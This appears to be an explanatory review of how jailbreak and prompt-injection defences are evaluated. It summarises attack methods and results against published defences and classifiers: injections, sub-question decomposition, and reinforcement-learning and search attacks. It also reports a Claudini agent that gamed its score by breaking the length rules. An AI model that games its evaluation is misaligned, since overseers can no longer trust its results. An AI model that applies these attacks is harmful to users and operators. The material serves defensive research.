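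Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read. The attacker chooses the action and so usually knows what the output should look like. Geiping and colleagues set up a car dealer's chatbot with instructions never to give refunds, and a 64-token attack made it promise one every time. In another test, a string of Chinese characters that a user might paste in for translation made the model return a link of the attacker's choosing. The link must be exact to work, but a refund can be promised in many wordings, so a test that checks for one fixed wording could miss some successful attacks.

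An exact target also suits attacks on a classifier, which has only a few possible outputs. In *Claudini*, the agents attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that screens messages for other systems, with the target of a "safe" verdict without reasoning first. The best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 unseen harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best published one. The attacker would still need to get an answer from the model behind the classifier.

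An attacker may fairly include the target string in an injected text, since they often have to name the action they want. The harm occurs when the system acts on instructions from someone with no authority to give them. An assistant that quotes a planted command while summarising an email has output the string without doing any harm, so the test should check whether the assistant acted on the command.

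Sometimes the target string has little to do with the goal. To waste a provider's computing power, Geiping and colleagues optimised for a short greeting repeated 24 times. The model soon stopped following that target and wrote gibberish, but its replies averaged 6,019 tokens, up from 128. An evaluator who looked for the greeting would not have learned whether the attack had wasted computing power.

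### Measuring what the attacker gains

If an attacker wants instructions or a secret, the evaluator could measure how much they learn from the attack. Computer security research has long measured leaks of secrets this way. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) defines leakage as the attacker's initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that remains. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits of uncertainty. If a reply reveals the first two digits, 100 values remain, so about 6.6 bits have leaked. This measure solves the repetition problem without a rule about length, because an attacker who already knows the PIN has no uncertainty, and a model that repeats it to them leaks nothing.

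Harmful instructions are harder, because nobody can list all the possible answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, avoid this by using multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge about biological and chemical weapons. A small language model plays the attacker. They record the probability it gives to the correct answer before and after it questions a larger model, and calculate what they call impermissible information leakage:

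IIL = p(after) · log(p(after) / p(before))

With natural logarithms, a rise in the attacker's confidence in the answer from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. An attacker who was certain of the answer from the start scores zero.

One experiment compared PAIR with an automated attack that, much like a mosaic prompt, splits the question into harmless-looking sub-questions, puts them to the larger model and combines the answers. A safety classifier screened every prompt and reply. The table shows the average leakage.

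| Attacker's model | Biology, sub-questions | Biology, PAIR | Chemistry, sub-questions | Chemistry, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The sub-questions leaked more in every comparison, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry was not statistically significant. A judge who read each reply separately might well have found no jailbreak. A criterion based on gain therefore counts attacks that a test for harmful replies would miss, as well as removing false successes.

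This measure is hard to apply because the result depends on who the attacker is. With the same larger model and the same questions, Mistral gained 0.95 in biology and Llama gained 0.59. The formula also gives the highest scores to attackers who start out badly wrong. A rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.9 scores 4.05, while a rise from 0.25 to 0.9 scores 1.15. An expert who needed only one more fact may gain little by this measure and still become more dangerous than an attacker who gained more.

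Evaluators also don't know what real attackers already know. The baseline in this study is a small model answering from memory, without a search engine, so some of the measured leakage may be information that anyone could look up. Testing only the best-informed attacker doesn't solve this. According to *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022), side information can either raise or lower the amount that leaks, and a privacy rule designed around a well-informed attacker may reveal more to one who knows less. Choosing the right option in a quiz is also very different from being able to carry out a dangerous procedure.

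A defence that limits gain directly would be very costly for ordinary users. Glukhov, Han and colleagues describe one that returns the model's reply with probability t and otherwise returns nothing:

t = the smaller of 1 and (permitted leakage / worst-case leakage of one reply)

If the permitted leakage is 0.1 and the worst case is 2, users get a reply 5% of the time. If the attacker can ask ten questions and the limit of 0.1 covers all of them, each reply may leak only 0.01, and users get a reply 0.5% of the time. This assumes that the leaks add up, but related replies could leak more together than the sum of their separate leaks. The defence can't distinguish an attacker from a student with the same question, so it withholds the same share of replies from both.

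An evaluator can't judge every attack by whether the attacker learned something. Someone who tricks a chatbot into promising a refund, or into posting a threat they wrote themselves, has succeeded without learning anything. In these cases, the evaluator should check whether the chatbot made the promise or posted the threat.

When attackers want instructions, evaluators can at least estimate what they gain from the model, as Wang and colleagues did by ignoring any detail already in the prompt. Evaluators who use an automated judge can also run the judge on the attack prompt. If the judge accepts the prompt itself as a harmful answer, a person should check what the model added.

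## When should a robustness claim be accepted?

A reviewer can test a robustness claim only if some result would refute it. For a jailbreak defence, a claim of that kind has this form:

*For these requests, an attacker with this access and this budget gets a forbidden output on at most a share p of them, whatever objective the attacker optimises.*

If 𝒜 is the set of all attackers who have that access and budget, the claim is:

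ASR(A) ≤ p, for every attacker A in 𝒜

The attacker's stated objective determines which attackers belong to 𝒜. If the claim doesn't state one, a developer can exclude every attacker who isn't trying to elicit "Sure, here is", and p then applies only to the attackers the developer prepared for.

Nobody can run every attack in 𝒜, so the evidence for p is a list of attacks and the share of requests on which at least one of them succeeded. If the attacks succeed on 2 of 100 sampled requests, the share among similar requests could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The claim should also include the share of ordinary tasks that the defended system still completes, because a system that refuses everything reaches p = 0.

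### Rewriting a vague claim

The headline claim for JBShield, the detector that reads a model's activations, leaves out most of these parts. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the detector cut the average success rate of "various jailbreak attacks" from 61% to 2% "across distinct LLMs".

| Part of the claim | In that sentence | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Missing | The dataset and the number of requests |
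| System | "distinct LLMs" | Each model's version, and whether JBShield only detected attacks or also steered the model |
| Access | Missing | Whether the attacker had the weights and the detector's settings |
| Budget | Missing | Steps or queries per request, and the number of fresh starts |
| Forbidden output | "attack success" | The judge, and how often it makes mistakes |
| Objective | "various jailbreak attacks" | What each attack optimised, and whether any targeted the detector |
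| Share p | 2%, an average | The highest rate that any attack reached on each model |

The average success rate across attacks is a poor substitute for p. If nine attacks never succeed and a tenth succeeds on 20% of requests, the average is 2%, but an attacker who knows the results will use the tenth. A paper can give the other details elsewhere, but readers usually quote and compare the headline result.

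Under the conditions of Derya and Sunar's re-test, the complete claim would be:

*For 100 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, with both stages of JBShield running, an attacker who has the weights and the detector's settings gets a harmful reply on at most a share p of them within 600 search steps per request, whatever objective the attacker optimises.*

Derya and Sunar's best attack on the full defence succeeded about 31% of the time, so p can't be 2%. The 2% figure may still be correct for the attacks that Zhang and colleagues averaged. They could keep it by naming those attacks and stating that they make no claim about others.

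### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues tested whether published defences would survive attackers with this freedom. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their 12 defences were of four types:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, such as documents and tool outputs, so that the model doesn't obey instructions in it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text, and RPO adds a safety prompt that an algorithm has optimised against known attacks.
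- Three train the model on examples of attacks: circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.
- Four are separate detectors that screen text: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key and flags the input if the model fails. MELON runs an AI agent a second time without the user's request and flags any action that occurs in both runs.

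Of the twelve defences, only RPO and circuit breakers were tested on a jailbreak benchmark, HarmBench. The other ten defend against prompt injection, so most of the evidence concerns attackers who want a particular action or phrase.

Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents use tools such as calendars and messaging. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks in tests that included GCG and some attacks adapted to the defence.

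Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, all of which repeatedly propose a prompt, score it, keep the best and try again. Gradient-based attacks such as GCG use the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes prompts and learns from their scores. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, up to 800 times per scenario. In the fourth family, people write the prompts. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and followed each defence's original test procedure, so the success rates don't rank the defences.

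Reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO and on 100% against circuit breakers. It forced StruQ's model to output a chosen word in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as on an undefended model. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

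The table gives success rates in percent on 80 AgentDojo scenarios for the remaining seven defences. The fixed attack is a template from the benchmark. The last column shows how many of the benchmark's ordinary tasks the agent still completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
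| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who tested only that model with only that attack could have reported a perfect score for a defence that did nothing.

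PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but the agent completed barely half as many tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defences that change the prompt add no robustness, but one of them, Spotlighting, lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. They expect a larger budget to raise the success rates on that model, but they didn't test this.

The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about how the defence worked. When the researchers gave it a full description, it found prompts that produced different behaviour in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

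The results don't show that using a target string caused the earlier, lower figures. The GCG attack on RPO reached 96%, almost as high as reinforcement learning, although it scored prompts only by the loss on a target. The reinforcement-learning attacks on RPO and circuit breakers used a score that added the HarmBench judge's rating to the likelihood of a target text. The strongest jailbreak results therefore came from combining a mixed objective with a different search method and a large budget, and the paper doesn't separate their effects.

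Nasr and colleagues' finding that adaptive attacks break most defences applies to defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text. They left out designs in which an agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because injected text then can't change the plan and the attack would fail in most of their scenarios. They note that such designs suit only some tasks.

### People as attackers

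Over 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text for an agent to read during a task and watched how it responded, without knowing whether a defence was in place.

The researchers compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios. On each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the participants as a group, because the search had only one run per scenario. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

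The competition also shows why a claim has to specify what its percentage counts. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, fewer than 1% of submissions worked, but someone always succeeded eventually. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. PromptGuard probably didn't help the attackers. Participants differed widely in skill, and some may have submitted the same text many times, so the success rate per submission depends on who entered.

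### The standard that Nasr and colleagues ask for

Nasr and colleagues want developers to try as hard as they can to break their own defence and to report that they failed. They consider a defence not robust if even a single adaptive attack breaks it, and surviving automated attacks necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They also warn against designing a defence to beat these particular attacks, since it could overfit to them.

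They ask companies to employ human attackers who know every detail of the defence. Academic researchers should attack their own defence by hand, because its designers are often best placed to find its weaknesses. Researchers should also release code that lets other people try prompts easily.

### Checks a reviewer can run

A reviewer rarely has time to design a new attack, but can ask for results that show whether the reported attack was any good.

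An attack's loss should predict its success on requests it wasn't optimised on. *Claudini* compared attack algorithms on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, where eliciting the target string, a "safe" verdict, was itself success. The researchers optimised each algorithm on one harmful request and evaluated it on 40 others. The last column below is e^−L, where L is the loss on the new requests. This is roughly the probability the model gave to the target.

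| Algorithm | Loss on the practice request | Loss on new requests | Success on new requests (%) | e^−L for new requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30 | 29 |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48 | 40 |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40 | 36 |
| Claude, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75 | 69 |

The algorithm with the lowest practice loss was the least successful, but the loss on new requests correctly ranked all five algorithms by success. A reviewer should therefore ask for the loss on new requests alongside the success rate. If the two are unrelated, as Zhu and colleagues found for affirmative prefixes, the attack was optimising the wrong quantity, and its failure is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

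Evaluators should also report attack success at several budgets. If success is still rising at the largest budget, the reported rate mostly reflects where the evaluator stopped. A flat curve is harder to interpret. Most of Nasr and colleagues' searches levelled off after 100 to 200 of their 800 queries, but results varied so much between runs that they thought several fresh starts would do better. Their attack on Data Sentinel at first received uniformly low scores because the model refused everything, so stopping then would have made the defence look strong. Partway through training, the attack found a few prompts that partly worked, and then improved quickly.

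When an attack that uses an affirmative prefix fails, the evaluator can start the reply with the target string and let the model continue. This diagnostic is useful even if the threat model doesn't allow attackers to prefill the reply. If the model then refuses or changes the subject, even a perfect search for that string would have failed, and the evaluator needs another objective. If the model continues with harmful content, the target was suitable, and the attack failed either because the search was too weak or because the defence prevents the model from opening with that string. A larger search budget can help distinguish the two. The check requires the model's weights or a service that allows prefilling.

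A robustness claim should rest on tests with several attack objectives. In the re-test of JBShield, changing only the weights within one formula moved the success rate from 0% to 50%, so a single failed objective is weak evidence of robustness. At least one objective should have no target string, and at least one should attack the signal the defence relies on. The developer should also list the objectives that failed, so that a reviewer can see how thoroughly they searched for a successful attack.

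Somebody should read the model's replies before a robustness claim is accepted, because an attack can score well without really succeeding. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the StruQ test, the attacker learned to write the target word over and over, which raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text.

An automated judge can also give different verdicts on the same reply. In *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025, revised 2026), Hong, Wu and colleagues had the HarmBench judge rate the same replies again with a different description of the request, and its verdicts changed. A reviewer therefore needs to know exactly what text the judge received. Human raters make mistakes too. Rando and colleagues point out that non-experts struggle to tell whether instructions for something like a bomb would work.

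Evaluators need to read a sample of the failed attacks as well as the successful ones, to see how many replies were refusals and how many were merely confused. Hong and colleagues found that a low success rate sometimes meant that a model had failed to carry out a disguised request, for instance because it couldn't follow the disguise. A more capable successor may understand the same request and answer it.

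### How much proof to ask for

*Claudini* proposes as a minimum standard that an AI agent should attack every new defence, and that a robustness claim isn't credible if the defence doesn't survive. This would take part of the testing away from developers, who have little reason to break their own defence. The test would also be repeatable, unlike a competition.

However, the agents in *Claudini* could change only the search algorithm, and they always optimised for a given target string. An agent that tests a jailbreak defence would have to be free to change the objective too. It would then need a judge to score its attacks, and it might learn to fool that judge. One *Claudini* agent ran out of real improvements after about 95 attempts and began to game the score, for example by making its suffix longer than the rules allowed. This lowered the loss on the practice request but didn't help on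 new ones.

The agents also relied on earlier work. When Claude Opus 4.6 began with a library of 33 published attacks, its best loss on random targets was 0.12, compared with 2.12 when it had only GCG and internet access. An unfamiliar kind of defence, with no such library to draw on, might survive an agent's attack and still be weak. *Claudini* also cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best agents broke 21% of published defences for image classifiers. An agent's failure to break a defence was therefore weak evidence of robustness then, though agents have improved since. An automated attack is a sensible minimum test, but surviving one does not guarantee robustness, a view Nasr and colleagues share.

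Hong and colleagues focus on what researchers should record. They treat every success rate as a joint measurement of a model, an attack, a defence, a sample of requests and a judge. Their platform stores the settings, replies, verdicts and query counts in machine-readable form, so other people can check whether two results are comparable or apply a new judge to the same replies. In their tests of 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, some defences turned safe replies into harmful ones, which an average would hide. The ranking of attack categories also changed when the researchers left out a single method.

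Such records would supply most of what is missing from the JBShield claim. But the attacker's objective is not one of the five, so it would have to be included in the attack's settings. A record can also be complete even when the test it describes is weak.

Rando and colleagues doubt that better procedures will be enough. They argue that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those with image classifiers, where many evaluations were already unreliable. Providers update closed models without announcing it, so nobody can be sure that a second researcher is testing the same system. A claim about a closed product should therefore state when the product was tested, and it can't be checked after the next update.

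They suggest that papers state whether they study real security risks or try to advance scientific understanding. When a paper studies real risks, a demonstrated attack can be valuable even if nobody can define the harm exactly. For scientific work, they prefer narrow, formally defined problems. They also consider the opposite view, that newer models are measurably harder to attack and the field is already making progress. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the strongest ones.

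These positions are mostly compatible. A reviewer can ask for an automated attack and a complete record and still, like Rando and colleagues, distrust the resulting number when the forbidden output is "harmful content". The number is more trustworthy when a computer can check the forbidden output. When a judge decides whether an output is forbidden, the claim should give p and the judge's measured error rate.

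### Authors with little compute

Nasr and colleagues don't limit the attacker's computing power, but they allow a defence to rely on a problem that is infeasible to solve, as cryptography does. A university group that applies this standard to its own defence may not be able to afford the evaluation. If reviewers enforced it strictly, only large companies could publish defences, and those companies also control access to the leading models.

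Some of the stronger tests take less compute than this suggests. In *Claudini*, one attack on the safeguard model had a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take about 50 minutes on a graphics card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. The budget for the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign was 10¹⁸ operations, or nearly three hours at the same speed, although a model of that size needs several cards. These figures exclude the cost of running the agent. Nasr and colleagues' search attack needs no gradients, so a group can run it through paid services. On 80 scenarios it used at most 64,000 queries for each combination of model and defence, and successful runs typically needed between 13 and 110.

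A small group can publish a new method with a narrower claim if it reports the attacks it was able to run, states the budget, and says it doesn't know what a stronger attacker would achieve. The paper may be worth accepting for its idea, but the reviewer should ask for the word "robust" to be removed from the abstract. Accepting weaker evidence of robustness from a small group would be a mistake, because the group's budget doesn't limit real attackers.

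### What conferences and benchmarks have accepted

Peer reviewers have accepted robustness claims that later failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen classifier defences recently published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, even though the developers had all attempted adaptive evaluations. A reviewer who checked only that a paper had a section on adaptive attacks would have accepted all thirteen.

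Zhang and colleagues published the defence JBShield in August 2025 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. The conference also evaluated JBShield's code and data and gave them badges for being available and functional. But according to Derya and Sunar, the published code did not include the modified objective behind the reported 0% success rate. A code evaluation can therefore confirm that a defence runs as described even when readers cannot check its most important negative result.

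USENIX Security accepted *SelfDefend*, which presents a defence that uses language models to screen requests. Its abstract states that the tuned models "are robust to adaptive jailbreaks and prompt injections", without naming the attackers' access, budget or objective. A reader can't tell from that sentence which result would refute the claim, though the omission doesn't mean the defence is weak. For 2026, the conference has also accepted the paper by Nasr and colleagues, which argues for a stricter test.

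Benchmark rules also affect these claims. AgentDojo comes only with fixed attacks, which developers' defences soon beat, and a low attack success rate is then mistaken for evidence of robustness. JailbreakBench limits the attacker's access but accepts attacks with any objective. Hong and colleagues' leaderboard shows only measurements made under compatible settings. *Claudini* proposes turning some benchmarks into environments where agents keep looking for better attacks, so a defence's measured robustness could fall after publication.

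Conferences that already evaluate code could adopt an easier rule now and ask for the code of every attack a paper reports, including the ones that failed.
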